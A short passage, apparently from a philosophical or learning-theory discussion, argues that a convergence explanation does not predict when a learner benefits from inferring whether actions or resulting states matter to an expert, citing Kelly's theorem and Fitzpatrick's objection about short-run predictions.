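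The convergence explanation does not predict the benefit either. A learner could start by assuming that actions don't matter and drop that assumption when an expert prefers one of two actions that lead to the same state. But in the first left–right layout, no method is guaranteed to find out whether C or the action matters, so Kelly's theorem does not apply. If the learner later saw other layouts, Fitzpatrick's objection about short-run predictions would still hold.
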